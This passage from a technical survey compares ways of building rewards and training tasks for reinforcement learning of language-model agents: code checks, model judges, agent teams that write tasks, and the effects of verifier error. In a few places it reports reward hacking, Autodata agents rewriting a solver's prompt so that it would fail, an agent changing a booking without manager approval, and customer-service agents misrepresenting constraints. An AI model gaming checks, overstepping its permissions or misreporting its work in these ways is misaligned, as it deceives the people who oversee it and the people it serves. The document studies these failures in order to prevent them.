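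| Half of each | 55.1% / 54.0% | 56.1% / 58.9% | 58.8% / 64.1% |

HERO had the best average in every row, though not on every individual test. Its lead over the reward model was smallest on the hard-to-check problems. Tao and colleagues chose these problems because the program had rejected a sampled solution to each, so the program was less reliable at identifying which solutions belonged in the upper band.

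Adding the two scores worked much worse. Tao and colleagues tried giving the code 10%, 50% and 90% of the weight, and the best of these sums reached 58.7% on the program-graded tests, barely above the 58.3% for code alone. Most of HERO's gain on those tests came from ranking the rejected solutions, some of which are nearly right, or right in a form the program can't read. When HERO ranked only the rejected solutions and gave every accepted solution the same reward, the policy still reached 61.4%.

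HERO also multiplies all the rewards for a problem by a weight that grows with the spread of the reward model's scores. Tao and colleagues credit this weighting with another 1.2 points on the program-graded tests. But the standard GRPO formula divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so a weight shared by the whole group cancels out. The weight can affect training only if the program applies it to the advantages instead or leaves out that division.

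### A judge that reads the code's evidence

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, let the judge make the final decision. In their system, Agent World Model, GPT-5 invents an application, such as a music service or a shop, and writes ten tasks for it. It then creates a database with sample records, the tools an agent can call, and a verification function for each task. The full set contains 1,000 applications and 10,000 tasks, and each application cost about 57 cents to generate.

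One task is to find the song "Blinding Lights" by The Weeknd and save it to an existing playlist called "Driving Vibes". The verification function opens copies of the database from before the agent started and after it finished. It looks up the user, the playlist and the song, and lists the playlist's tracks in both copies. It then reports how many tracks there were before and after, which ones are new, and whether the requested song is among them.

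This function passes its findings to the judge instead of returning pass or fail like the refund check in the previous section. The judge also receives a description of what success and failure should look like, which GPT-5 wrote at the same time as the function. The function queries only the records GPT-5 selected as relevant, so it would not report a change to a different playlist, though the judge might still notice that change in the trajectory.

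The judge is also GPT-5. Its prompt warns that the code's results "may be empty, erroneous, or inaccurate" and asks for one of four verdicts:

| Verdict | When it applies | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | The trajectory shows success and the database confirms it | 1.0 |
| Partially Completed | The agent made some progress, or the database shows an unfinished task | 0.1 |
| Agent Error | The agent made a mistake, such as passing invalid values to a tool | 0 |
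| Environment Error | A server or tool failed on a valid request | 0 |

A separate rule checks the format of each step. A malformed tool call, or a call to a tool that doesn't exist, ends the attempt immediately with a reward of −1. Without this rule, more than 20% of calls were still malformed after 50 training steps.

GRPO scores each attempt relative to the others at the same task. The roughly 4% of training attempts that ended in an environment error got a reward of zero, the same as attempts that failed through an agent's own mistake. If other attempts at the task succeed, training makes the agent's actions in the failed attempt less likely, even if they didn't cause the error. Partial credit can also have as much effect as full credit. Wang and colleagues sample 16 attempts per task. If one is partly complete and the other 15 earn zero, its advantage is +3.87, the same as with a reward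 of 1.0.

Two examples show how the judge and the code can correct each other. In the first, a tool misbehaved while the agent was creating a routine, and the database looked the same before and after. A code check that required a change would have failed the attempt, but the judge correctly concluded from the trajectory that the task was done. In the second, an error led the agent to create a duplicate event and add a session to the duplicate. Every later call succeeded, so the trajectory looked fine, but the code check showed that the intended event had not changed.

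To measure the effect on training, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with three different rewards. The judge-only reward used the trajectory without the database findings. The code-only reward turned the database changes and the agent's final answer into a 1 or a 0. The tests were BFCLv3, which covers many kinds of tool call, τ²-bench, and MCP-Universe, which uses real online services:

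| Model and reward | BFCLv3 | τ²-bench, one attempt | τ²-bench, best of four | MCP-Universe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, untrained | 54.9% | 15.8% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| 4B, judge only | 51.9% | 15.7% | 36.0% | 6.7% |
| 4B, code only | 55.7% | 14.9% | 32.0% | 6.2% |
| 4B, combined | 64.5% | 22.6% | 43.9% | 6.7% |
| 8B, untrained | 53.8% | 26.4% | 50.7% | 6.7% |
| 8B, judge only | 55.5% | 26.4% | 52.5% | 10.6% |
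| 8B, code only | 60.0% | 29.6% | 52.9% | 5.6% |
| 8B, combined | 65.9% | 33.5% | 55.4% | 11.2% |
| 14B, untrained | 61.3% | 36.7% | 55.4% | 8.4% |
| 14B, judge only | 65.4% | 31.0% | 55.8% | 10.6% |
| 14B, code only | 65.0% | 29.5% | 53.6% | 8.4% |
| 14B, combined | 70.2% | 39.0% | 57.2% | 12.3% |

The combined reward was best or tied for best on all 12 measures, and it improved on the untrained model every time. Training with either reward alone sometimes made the model worse. On first attempts at τ²-bench, each one left the 14-billion-parameter model scoring more than five points lower than before training.

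Wang and colleagues write that code alone improves on the judge alone, but it did so on only four of the 12 measures, three of them with the 8-billion-parameter model. The judge alone was better on all four measures for the 14-billion-parameter model. The results therefore support combining the two much more strongly than they support preferring code to a judge.

Some of the differences are also tiny. The MCP-Universe scores are consistent with a set of 179 tasks. If that is the size of the set, the combined reward beat the judge by one task at 8 billion parameters. The code-only reward also gave no partial credit, so part of the combined reward's advantage over it may come from having a middle grade, which provides a training signal when no attempt in a group succeeds.

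The system also depends heavily on GPT-5, which both wrote the checks and served as the judge. If it misunderstood a task when writing the check, it could easily make the same mistake when judging. The applications also had faults. When GPT-5.1 reviewed 100 of them, it reported at least one bug in 74 and judged 14% of the tasks to be blocked. However, GPT-5 did not write the three benchmarks, so the higher scores are good evidence that the trained model learned something useful from the combined reward despite these problems.

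They are weaker evidence that the individual verdicts were right. To test the judge, Wang and colleagues had three models grade the same 100 trajectories five times each. GPT-5.1 gave the same pass-or-fail verdict all five times on 90.8% of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 82.0% and Qwen3.5 on 76.3%. The test measured only consistency and left out GPT-5, the judge that supplied the rewards.

### Choosing or writing a check for each request

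Agent World Model can prepare a check for every task because GPT-5 writes the tasks in advance. A general assistant gets requests that nobody prepared for, such as a poem of exactly 60 words or a biography full of dates, so several groups have built systems that decide what to check after seeing the request.

*Agentic Reward Modeling* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) starts with an ordinary preference model and adds checks where they apply. A language model reads the request and picks from two checkers. One looks for factual differences between two candidate answers, gathers evidence about those differences and scores each answer. Checking only the differences takes fewer searches than checking every claim. The other checker extracts explicit constraints, such as a word limit, then writes and runs a Python program for each. If a program crashes, the checker uses the error message to fix it.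 The final reward adds the preference score and the checkers' scores with equal weight.

On three tests of choosing the better of two answers, the preference model alone averaged 56.5%, GPT-4o mini alone as the judge averaged 45.9%, and the full system, with GPT-4o mini in all the other roles, averaged 72.5%. When Peng and colleagues replaced the constraint programs with a simple score from the same model, accuracy on the test of explicit constraints dropped from 75.5% to 60.4%. Giving the fact-checker a search engine lowered the overall average slightly, to 70.3%, possibly because the search results included irrelevant material.

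The router also makes mistakes, and a correct check doesn't help if the router doesn't call it. Always calling the right specialist would have raised accuracy by about two to four points with GPT-4o mini. With the weaker Llama 3 8B, it would have raised accuracy on one factual test from 52.9% to 73.1%.

Peng and colleagues used the system to label pairs of answers as better and worse, then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the pairs. When the answers came from the model itself, training on these labels gave better results than training on labels from the preference model alone, including 58.2% against 52.7% on an instruction-following test. When the answers came from other models, the results were mixed. In both cases the model learned from fixed pairs, so the experiment doesn't show how reliable the reward would be in reinforcement learning, where the model keeps producing new answers.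 Because the system adds its scores, a high enough preference score can outweigh a failed constraint, which HERO's bands are meant to prevent.

In *RLAR* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an agent looks through a library of reward tools for each request and either picks one or adds a new one. To add a tool, the agent can search Hugging Face, an online repository of models, for a suitable reward model and write the code to run it. It can also plan up to five ways of checking the answer with a program and implement the best. Each new tool has to pass a review before it joins the library, and programs also have to run without errors.

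Training with RLAR as the reward on a mixture of mathematics, coding, translation and chat raised Llama 3.1 8B's average score from 37.8 to 41.7, and Qwen3 8B's from 29.1 to 47.2. Using GPT-5 to judge every answer gave 39.9 and 45.9, and rewards that Feng and colleagues chose by hand gave 33.6 and 44.4. RLAR used 23.7 million tokens of paid model calls, compared with about 120 million for the GPT-5 judge, because a program or a small reward model can score answers without calling GPT-5 again.

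Qwen's large gain partly reflects formatting. Its GSM8K score rose from 32.0% to 93.7%, and that test requires a particular marker before the answer. Training with three of the fixed reward models reduced the same score to zero because the policy learned to use another test's format everywhere. GPT-5 also both powers RLAR and grades the chat answers, and it provides half of the translation score. On chat, the policy trained directly on GPT-5's judgments did best, as one might expect when the same model sets the reward and grades the answers.

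Feng and colleagues tested the choice of tool separately, on 400 questions, each with one good answer and three bad ones. The agent could choose among 50 reward models. The best single model passed 87.2% of the questions, and letting GPT-5.1 pick a model for each question raised this to 90.4%. Averaging the top two models gave 87.4%, the top ten 77.9% and all 50 51.5%, compared with 78.4% from picking a model at random. When only one model scores a question well, averaging lets the other scores outweigh it. Selection avoids this, but the agent relies on each model's published description, which its developer can exaggerate.

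*RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checks a single point in each answer. One model writes a biography, and a second, the critic, names one claim as probably false. An external validator compares the claim with Wikipedia. If the claim is false, the critic earns 1 and the writer 0; otherwise the writer earns 1 and the critic 0. The writer is certain to earn the reward only if the biography has no false claims. Here a language model picks out a possible error and the outside check decides whether it is one, which reverses the arrangement in Agent World Model.

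RLAC raised the share of correct facts in Qwen3-8B's eight-sentence biographies from 65.3% to 88.9%. Checking every fact gave 86.7% and took 5.7 times as many calls to the validator. In programming, RLAC's critic proposes a test case that it predicts the program will fail. Training this way on 2,000 problems raised Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct's average from 55.1% to 56.6%, using 192,000 test runs. Training with a reward based on fixed tests reached 55.9%, using about 22,000 problems and 7.86 million test runs.

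The validator and the critic both have to work. When Wu and colleagues replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones, Qwen3-4B's share of correct facts fell slightly below its starting point, from 61.9% to 60.7%. When they froze the critic instead of training it, the share rose to 82.5%, a little higher than the 81.7% with a trained critic. But Qwen3-4B reached that share by making fewer claims, and it gave only 17.8 correct facts per biography, compared with 21.6 with a trained critic. In programming, the share of the frozen critic's tests that exposed a real bug fell from 42.3% to 33.9% as the policy learned to avoid them.

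### Who should have the last word

When the code check rejects an answer that the judge rates highly, HERO keeps the rejection, while Agent World Model lets the judge overrule it.

Code checks help because learned scores are vulnerable to reward hacking. Tao and colleagues saw this when they used the reward model alone on hard-to-check problems. Within 100 steps, its average score rose from below 5 to over 30, while accuracy on MATH500 fell from about 75% to under 20%. A band limits the damage, because an answer that fails the code check can't outrank one that passes, however highly the reward model scores it. In the shop, a refund to the wrong card would count as a failure however the agent explained it.

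Wang and colleagues reply that a code check's verdict can be final only if success is fully specified and visible in the end state, and often it isn't. Tools time out, or the record the agent was supposed to create already exists. Wang and colleagues also note that even established benchmarks such as τ²-bench and SWE-bench needed corrections after their checks rejected good work or accepted bad work. When the code check's verdict is final, each mistaken rejection penalizes an agent that did the job, and nothing in the system can correct the error.

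The experiments don't show which position is right, because the two groups started with very different code and neither tried the other's rule on its own tasks. Tao and colleagues had a mature mathematics program that accepted almost no wrong answers, while Wang and colleagues had thousands of programs that a model had written for buggy applications. A reasonable rule would make the code's result final for facts the code can fully check, such as which card received the money, and let a judge review rejections that might come from a broken tool or an outdated check.

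A poor code check can still help if it doesn't decide the result on its own. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier that was right only 25% to 39% of the time when it accepted an answer. Using it to adjust the weight of votes among a model's own answers improved training in all 15 comparisons, while using it to discard answers made training worse. They say it is unresolved whether developers should prioritize a low false-positive rate or try to keep both false positives and false negatives low.

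The right rule can also change during training. In the worked example with independent errors, which checker is more often right when they disagree depends on how good the agent is:

| Disagreement | 200 of 1,000 attempts are good | 800 of 1,000 attempts are good |
|---|---|---|
| Code rejects, judge accepts | The code is right 84% of the time | The judge is right 75% of the time |
| Code accepts, judge rejects | The judge is right 79% of the time | The code is right 81% of the time |

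When the code check and the judge disagree about a weak agent's work, the one that rejects it is usually right, which favours requiring both to accept. Once the agent is strong, the one that accepts is usually right, even though neither checker's error rates have changed. A developer who chooses the code check or the judge to settle disagreements at the start of training would therefore need to test that choice again as the agent improves, by having experts review a sample of the disagreements.

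## Using a supervised team of agents to make training tasks

As an agent improves, it starts to pass some of its training tasks every time, and GRPO gets no training signal from those tasks. Developers then need harder tasks with reliable checks, and a team of agents can write both. VeriEnv and Agent World Model do this for tasks whose results are recorded in a database. For an open question with no database to check, the team has to write a rubric and then test whether the question is useful for training.

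Researchers usually get such questions by giving one model a document and having it reason its way to a question in a single pass. Kulikov, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Autodata*, tried this at Meta with computer-science papers. A model with 4 billion parameters averaged 0.677 on the resulting rubrics, and one with 397 billion averaged 0.696. The questions were so easy that the larger model scored barely higher. They therefore built a team of agents that keeps writing questions until one separates the two models.

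### How Autodata finds a question

The orchestrator sends each paper to a task writer, which returns context, a question, a reference answer and a weighted rubric. A quality checker then rejects the question if the context gives away the answer, the question asks only for recall, or the rubric is malformed. The orchestrator, task writer and quality checker are all Kimi-K2.6.

If the question passes, the smaller model, called the weak solver, answers it three times, and a judge scores each answer against the rubric. To save computation, the larger model, or strong solver, answers only if the weak solver did badly enough. Neither solver sees the paper. The orchestrator accepts the question if the strong solver averages at least 0.65, the weak solver averages below 0.5, and the gap between them is at least 0.20:

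| Weak solver | Strong solver | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | Not run | Reject | Too easy |
| 0.35 | 0.50 | Reject | The strong solver fails too |
| 0.48 | 0.66 | Reject | The gap is only 0.18 |
| 0.48 | 0.93 | Accept | All three conditions hold |

The first three rows are invented. The last comes from an earlier account, Meta's *Autodata* of April 2026, which follows one computer-science paper through the loop. The team's first five questions about the paper failed, and the sixth, with a rubric of 12 criteria, passed. After a failure, the orchestrator gives the task writer a list of the rejected questions and their scores, sorted by flaw, and asks for a completely new question from another angle.

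When the team writes a question from a paper, its first attempt usually asks for a broad summary. Later attempts ask about a particular step of an algorithm or the reason for a design choice. If the source were the shop's returns policy, the team might first ask how long customers have to return an item, and later ask what the shop owes someone who returns one of two discounted bottles after paying partly with a gift card.

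Accepted questions took 6.59 rounds on average. Of 880 failed rounds, 80% failed because the question was too easy and 13% because the strong solver could not answer it reliably. The gap between the solvers' average scores rose from 0.019 to 0.314, mostly because the weak solver's average fell to 0.458. The strong solver's average rose to 0.772. The orchestrator's printed instructions set looser limits than the stated rule, including a weak solver average of up to 0.65, so some accepted questions may be easier than the rule implies.

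Searching until a question passes can also let in bad questions by luck. If a question that is too easy has a 10% chance of looking hard in three attempts, the chance that at least one of six such questions gets through is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%. Luck does not seem to explain most of the acceptances here, because the small model averaged 0.366 when it later answered a sample of the accepted questions again. If many had been accepted by luck, its score would have been higher.

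The process is wasteful. More than 10,000 papers yielded 2,800 accepted questions. A final quality check then removed over half of those questions, even though each had already passed a similar check inside the loop.

### Training on the accepted questions

Kulikov and colleagues trained the weak solver, Qwen3.5-4B, with GRPO on 1,300 questions from each method. They held out 100 questions of each kind as tests:

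| Training data | Test of ordinary questions | Test of Autodata questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.630 | 0.366 |
| Ordinary synthetic questions | 0.727 | 0.500 |
| Autodata questions | 0.774 | 0.632 |

The model trained on Autodata had an advantage on the harder test because its questions came from the same process as the model's training data. But it also did better on the ordinary questions, where the other model had that advantage.

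A more serious weakness is that Kimi-K2.6 orchestrated the work, wrote the questions, judged the solvers, supplied the training reward and graded the final tests. A policy that learned to write the kind of answer Kimi scores highly would score higher without getting any better at computer science. This problem is less likely to distort the comparison between the two trained models than the rise from 0.366, because both models learned from Kimi's scores, but the experiment includes no outside test to show whether it happened.

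### Legal questions and mathematics

The legal experiment does have an outside test, PRBench-Legal, which contains 500 prompts with expert-written rubrics. Here ordinary generation had the opposite fault, in that many questions were too hard for the weak solver. The weak solver averaged 0.159 and the strong solver 0.717, so most questions would have satisfied the computer-science rule. But on many of them the weak solver scored zero in at least four of five attempts, which leaves GRPO almost no differences in score to learn from.

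Kulikov and colleagues replaced the fixed thresholds with a judge that reads five attempts by the weak solver and three by the strong one, then decides whether the question would be useful for GRPO. A program can still reject a question the judge accepts, for instance if it exceeds 1,000 characters or contains a phrase typical of a case summary. After an average of about five rounds, the weak solver's score rose to 0.283 and the gap between the two solvers narrowed from 0.558 to 0.415. The typical spread between attempts at the same question grew from 7.9 to 12.6 percentage points.

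They then trained Qwen3.5-4B on 2,800 questions of each kind:

| Model | Graded by GPT-5 | Graded by Kimi-K2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 4B, no further training | 0.280 | 0.245 |
| 4B, ordinary synthetic questions | 0.377 | 0.343 |
| 4B, Autodata questions | 0.441 | 0.393 |
| 397B, no further training | 0.404 | 0.358 |

GPT-5 had no part in making the data, so its agreement with Kimi is good evidence that the improvement doesn't come only from fitting Kimi's preferences. But the benchmark was not entirely separate from the data, because the task writer's instructions describe PRBench, quote both solvers' scores on it and ask for similar questions. The same writer produced the ordinary questions, so this can't explain the whole lead. The loop also cut the average question from 1,569 characters to 900, closer to PRBench's short prompts, which may explain some of the gain.

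In mathematics, the team accepted a problem if the weak solver got it right at most once in four attempts and the strong solver at least three times. The outside test was the Principia benchmark, which has 2,113 problems drawn from existing human-labelled sets. Training on 9,000 ordinary synthetic problems raised the 4B model's score from 50.43% to 51.10%, and training on 9,000 Autodata problems instead raised it to 51.47%. The difference of 0.37 points is about eight problems, too few to show that the extra work improved training.

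The mathematics results also show that scores can improve without better reasoning. The model ran out of its 65,536-token allowance on 17.06% of benchmark answers before training and 1.85% afterwards. On held-out Autodata problems, 55% of the answers that changed from wrong to right did so because the model now finished within the limit.

### Optimizing the team's instructions

Kulikov and colleagues also automated the work of improving the instructions that produced the computer-science questions. One model reads records of the team's attempts and diagnoses why questions failed. A coding agent edits the instructions accordingly, and a program keeps the new version if it produces more acceptable questions than the version it was edited from on a separate set of papers. Over 233 rounds of editing, the share of questions that met the acceptance rule rose from 62.1% to 79.6%.

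Some of the edits were simple repairs, such as requiring whole-number weights so that the scoring program could read the rubric. Others changed what the team looked for. The optimizer removed criteria that subtracted points for errors, because they were often applied wrongly and lowered the strong solver's score. It also added a rule that a question is too easy if a solver could answer it without reading the paper.

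That last edit may create a bias. Neither solver sees the paper, so a question that depends on its details could favour the model that remembers more of the paper from its original training. The gap between the solvers would then be large even though the question didn't test reasoning. Kulikov and colleagues did find that some questions were tied too closely to particular experimental numbers. The 79.6% measures how often questions pass the rule, not whether training on them produces a better model.

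Some agents in the team also changed the weak solver's prompt to tell it to be weak, which widens the gap without improving the question. Kulikov and colleagues responded by restricting what the agents could do.

### Anchoring tasks in code or shared records

A solver gap shows that one model scores higher than another on a question, but not that the question's reference answer is right. Other pipelines start with something that constrains the answer, such as a program, a set of records or a known tool call.

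*Loong* (Huang, Rishabh and colleagues, 2026) starts with 8,729 questions from 12 fields, including chemistry, finance and logic. Each question has a verified answer and, in most fields, code that computes it. One agent writes a new question modelled on these, and another writes a program to answer it. In the full design, a model also works out the answer in ordinary language, and the system keeps the question only if the two answers match.

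Keeping only the questions on which the program and the written reasoning agree removes many wrong answers, but it also removes a larger share of the hard questions than of the easy ones. Suppose the program is right on 90% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones, and the written reasoning is right on 90% and 50%. If their errors are independent and they never make the same mistake, they agree on 81% of the easy questions and 30% of the hard ones. If half the questions were hard before filtering, only 27% are hard afterward. The filter also keeps a wrong answer if both methods misread the question in the same way.

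Huang and colleagues tested a related filter, in which a program had to run and DeepSeek-R1 had to approve the question and the code. Of the physics questions written to imitate a few examples, 93.9% passed, compared with about 56% when the writer made existing questions more complex. DeepSeek-R1 answered 93.2% of the imitations correctly and 70.3% of the complex questions, so the filter rejected the most questions from the method that seemed to produce the hardest ones. Wrong reference answers could explain part of the drop in accuracy. Huang and colleagues leave reinforcement learning on these questions to future work.

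When agents generate conversations that use tools, the simulated tools can contradict one another. One sub-agent might report that Mei Davis paid by credit card and another that she used a gift card, and a model trained on the conversation would learn to ignore the conflict. *State-Grounded Multi-Agent Synthetic Data Generation for Tool-Augmented LLMs* (Khedar, Eshita and colleagues, 2026) describes PayPal's StateGen, which prevents this by giving all the sub-agents one shared record. The orchestrator calls each sub-agent as it would a tool. A model simulates the reply from the current record, and another model, the state manager, updates the record before the next call.

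StateGen also checks each scenario before any conversation starts. For example, a program tests that a customer who disputes a charge has at least one transaction. Other models then judge whether the goal is achievable and whether the amounts are consistent. After the conversation, a judge scores it on eight criteria.

Across 49,331 conversations, the average score was 9.66 out of 10 for avoiding invented tool calls and results, but 5.52 for achieving the customer's goal, so a consistent record evidently doesn't make the agent competent. It is unclear how much of the 9.66 is due to the shared record, because Khedar and colleagues did not test the system without it or calibrate the judge against human judgments. The state manager is a language model and can make mistakes in complex updates. Khedar and colleagues have not reported training a model on the data.

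They suggest fine-tuning a smaller model on the 10% of conversations that the judge scored highest. Success rates ranged from 51.2% to 67.0% across eight types of simulated customer, so this filter would probably remove many conversations with the difficult customers an agent could learn most from.

*Controllable and Verifiable Tool-Use Data Synthesis for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes COVERT, which makes tasks harder without changing the correct tool call. COVERT starts with a simple request, such as one for Tesla's share price, and the call that answers it. Two programs check the format and the tool's rules, and a model checks that the call makes sense. COVERT then adds similar but useless tools, refers to the company indirectly, or places the result in a long log. The original call and answer remain correct, so a program can compute the reward by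 comparing the agent's output with them.

Other changes alter what the agent should say. For example, if the tool returns a connection error, the agent should report the failure instead of inventing a price. A small judge model checks whether the agent reported it, and a label with the expected behaviour narrows the judge's task. Xu and colleagues have not measured how often that judge agrees with people.

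Training on these tasks raised Qwen2.5-14B from 56.5% to 59.9% on BFCL v3 and from 53.0% to 59.3% on ACEBench, both outside benchmarks of tool use. The gains were largest where the tests resembled the changes. The model got better at recognizing when no available tool was relevant (69.3% to 81.2%) but worse at recognizing when one was (83.3% to 72.2%). On BFCL's longer conversations, accuracy fell from 15.6% to 14.9%. COVERT's simulated tools return a useful result for the reference call and an error for anything else, so an agent that finds another valid route gets no credit.

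Tool-use tasks can also begin with the solution. *SENTINEL* (2026) describes earlier methods that run a sequence of tool calls first and then write a request to fit it, which guarantees that a solution exists. SENTINEL itself writes new tasks that target the policy's current weaknesses during training.

### What difficulty filters remove

Most pipelines also filter by pass rate, the share of attempts at a task that succeed. *SwS* (2025) keeps mathematics problems that the model gets right 25% to 75% of the time, which are about 35% of those generated. *ProgAgent* (2026), which makes tool-use tasks, has DeepSeek V4 Pro attempt each one eight times and keeps tasks with a pass rate above zero and below 80%.

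The upper limit removes tasks that would mostly produce unanimous groups. The best limits are not obvious, because a narrower range leaves less data. *QUBRIC* (2026), which trains on rubrics, compared three ranges. Training on tasks with pass rates of 20–50% gave the best results on ArenaHard, a general test, and the 40–60% range gave the best results on a legal test. The 10–30% range was weakest overall, but it supplied only 3,500 examples, compared with about 8,000 for each of the others.

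Pass rates from a few attempts are also noisy. A model that can do a task one time in twenty will usually fail all eight attempts, and ProgAgent's filter would then discard the task as impossible. More attempts would help, but they take a lot of compute, and *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) tries to avoid them by predicting a task's training value from the internal activity of the model that wrote it.

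The lower limit rests on the assumption that many tasks fail because they are ambiguous or have wrong answers. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) drops tasks that even a strong model always fails for this reason. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested the assumption on SWE-Gym, a collection of real software bugs with hidden tests.

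They had two models compare each test with the bug report and flag any that might reject a correct fix. Coding agents then wrote alternative fixes that followed the report, and a flag counted only if the tests rejected one of these fixes. In their sample, 74% of the tasks that a 9-billion-parameter model never solved in eight attempts had tests that rejected correct fixes, compared with 20% of the tasks it sometimes solved.

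It would seem to follow that dropping the unsolved tasks removes most of the harm. Zhang and colleagues trained the model on sets of 512 tasks to find out, with three runs for each set:

| Training set | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2% | 53.8% |
| Original tasks | 60.2% | 53.5% |
| Original tasks, with never-solved ones replaced | 61.3% | 51.4% |
| Audited tasks | 62.6% | 56.2% |

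The pass-rate filter gave no gain on average over the original tasks, while the audit added 2.4 and 2.7 points. Individual runs overlapped on each benchmark, so the size of the advantage is uncertain, but how GRPO works explains it. A faulty task that the model never solves hardly affects the policy, because it produces groups whose rewards are all zero. Such tasks made up 11.1% of the groups in training on the original set but only 0.9% of the groups that produced an update. The filter keeps all the faulty tasks that the model sometimes solved, and these supplied 19.5% of the updates.

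In one of these tasks, the bug report asked for a warning but did not give its wording, and a hidden test required an exact sentence. All eight attempts in one group added a warning, but only two used the required sentence and passed, so GRPO rewarded the policy for matching the wording.

The filter also discards sound tasks that are just hard. In the audited set, the never-solved tasks that passed the audit began to yield some reward during training and supplied 6.9% of the updates. A developer who drops every unsolved task therefore biases the training set towards tasks the model can already do.

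A strong solver, as in Autodata, can rescue some of these hard tasks by showing that a solution exists. But it can't show that the check is fair, because it might pass by matching an arbitrary detail that the weak solver missed. Other pipelines inspect the checks themselves. *Agent World Model in the Wild* (2026) puts each task through five quality gates after several agents have attempted it, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a repair agent that corrects errors and adjusts checks that are too easy or too hard. Repair often fails, though. When Zhang and colleagues tried to fix 588 faulty tasks by adding the missing requirement to the bug report, only 184 passed a second audit.

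Running alternative fixes for thousands of tasks takes a lot of compute, and having a model read the tests without running anything might work nearly as well. One model's judgment from reading alone matched the final verdict on 91% of tasks, and the other's on 95%. Zhang and colleagues have not tested whether training on tasks selected this way would bring the same gain.

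## Using a check as the reward, and what its errors do to training

A slow check or an occasional crash is tolerable in a benchmark but does more harm in training, because the policy waits for each result and then changes in response to it. These faults waste computing time or teach the policy the wrong behaviour. ThinkingBox, a test environment from Microsoft, uses the same check for benchmarking and training, and shows what developers have to add before a check can serve as a reward.

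### What a training reward needs

*One Success Isn't Reliability* uses a system called ThinkingBox, which checks the final records in 507 customer-service and office tasks against a correct final state. Each task has one or more pass-or-fail conditions. The score is the product of their results, so a single failure makes it zero. This score is also the training reward.

Speed matters more in training than in testing. Testing one model on the benchmark takes 20 attempts at each task, or 10,140 in total, but no later step has to wait for the results. The largest training run scheduled 7,200 attempts over 50 steps, and the same 24 graphics processors ran the attempts and updated the model, so a late verdict delayed the next update. Comparing databases takes almost no time, but a model judge can be expensive. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) puts the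 cost of grading 1,000 medical answers at $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $0.45 with Gemma 4 26B, a small open model. At those rates, grading a run of 96,000 attempts would cost about $12,800 with Opus and $43 with Gemma. The comparison slightly favours Gemma because it graded up to three criteria per call, while Opus graded one.

Attempts also have to be isolated from one another. If eight attempts at Mei Davis's refund shared a database, the first to succeed would leave the other seven with an order that had already been returned, and their rewards would depend on which attempt ran first. ThinkingBox gives every attempt its own tools and a fresh copy of the records.

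When the environment fails, a benchmark can rerun the attempt, but training needs a reward immediately. Agent World Model gives zero. In two of the three ThinkingBox runs, the developers dropped any group that timed out. This avoids penalizing the policy for a slow server, but it also spares an agent that caused the timeout by looping. Answers that reach the length limit pose the same problem. Gupta and Joshi report that penalizing them acts like random error in the reward, and that leaving them out helps when the limit is short but not when it is long.

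GRPO also needs attempts at the same task to earn different rewards. The ThinkingBox developers estimated the untrained model's pass rate on each candidate task and dropped tasks with estimates below 8% or above 90%. This left only 187 tasks for the largest run. During that run, they also replaced groups of attempts that all got the same reward.

Partial credit can also create useful differences in reward. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes two attempts at a factual question, one wrong and the other an admission that the model doesn't know. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, both attempts get the same reward and the policy learns nothing from them. If an admission earns 0, its advantage is +1 and the wrong answer's is −1. Across four sets of questions, with search results available, Llama 3.1 8B gave wrong answers 47.7% of the time after training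 with the two-level reward and 18.8% with the three-level one. The three-level reward also led to fewer right answers, 44.4% compared with 52.2%. The shop might want to give a middle grade like this to an agent that passes a difficult refund to a person.

### What ThinkingBox training achieved

The ThinkingBox developers trained Qwen3.8-27B with the plain pass-or-fail reward, on tasks that were not in the benchmark:

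| Tasks | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Retail | 64.0% | 67.9% |
| Car insurance | 47.9% | 56.5% |
| Hotel bookings | 53.4% | 62.7% |
| Bank IT support | 47.9% | 62.4% |
| Consulting IT and HR | 45.7% | 54.5% |
| All | 51.7% | 60.8% |

The trained model scored higher than GPT-6 Astra (58.3%) but lower than Claude Opus 5 (66.5%). A smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, improved from 5.7% to 13.3%. These figures come from the best checkpoint of one run per model, so luck may account for part of the gains.

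Training improved reliability more than average success. *ThinkingBox*, Microsoft's account of the training (Kundu and Milletari, 2026), reports that the number of tasks the 27-billion-parameter model passed in all 20 attempts rose from 38 to 107. The research paper gives the untrained model a score equivalent to about 55 tasks on this measure, so the true increase may be smaller. In one task, a traveller asks to change a $1,450 hotel booking, and the change needs a manager's approval. The untrained model made the change without approval in 15 of 20 attempts, and the trained model never did.

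In 477 of the 507 benchmark tasks, though, the check doesn't cover what the agent tells the customer, so an agent can make the right change, describe it wrongly and still pass. Training on this reward can't teach honest reporting. Uber found similar faults in a training environment it built for customer-service agents. *Beyond Static Evaluation* (Arora, Nigam and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the reward depended only on the outcome, agents misrepresented a constraint in about 40% of the episodes that earned a reward, and made something up in about 3.8%. Uber added checks that compare factual claims in the reply with what the tools returned.

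### How random errors weaken the signal

Suppose an attempt deserves a reward r\* of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The verifier accepts a share ρ+ of wrong attempts (false positives) and rejects a share ρ− of right ones (false negatives). If these errors are random, a wrong attempt earns ρ+ on average and a right one earns 1 − ρ−. One formula covers both:

Expected reward = ρ+ + (1 − ρ+ − ρ−) r\*

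GRPO subtracts the group's average, so the constant ρ+ disappears. What remains is the difference between right and wrong attempts, multiplied by:

J = 1 − ρ+ − ρ−

J is also the share of correct attempts the verifier accepts minus the share of wrong ones it accepts. It is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that accepts both at the same rate, and negative for one that accepts wrong attempts at a higher rate than correct ones.

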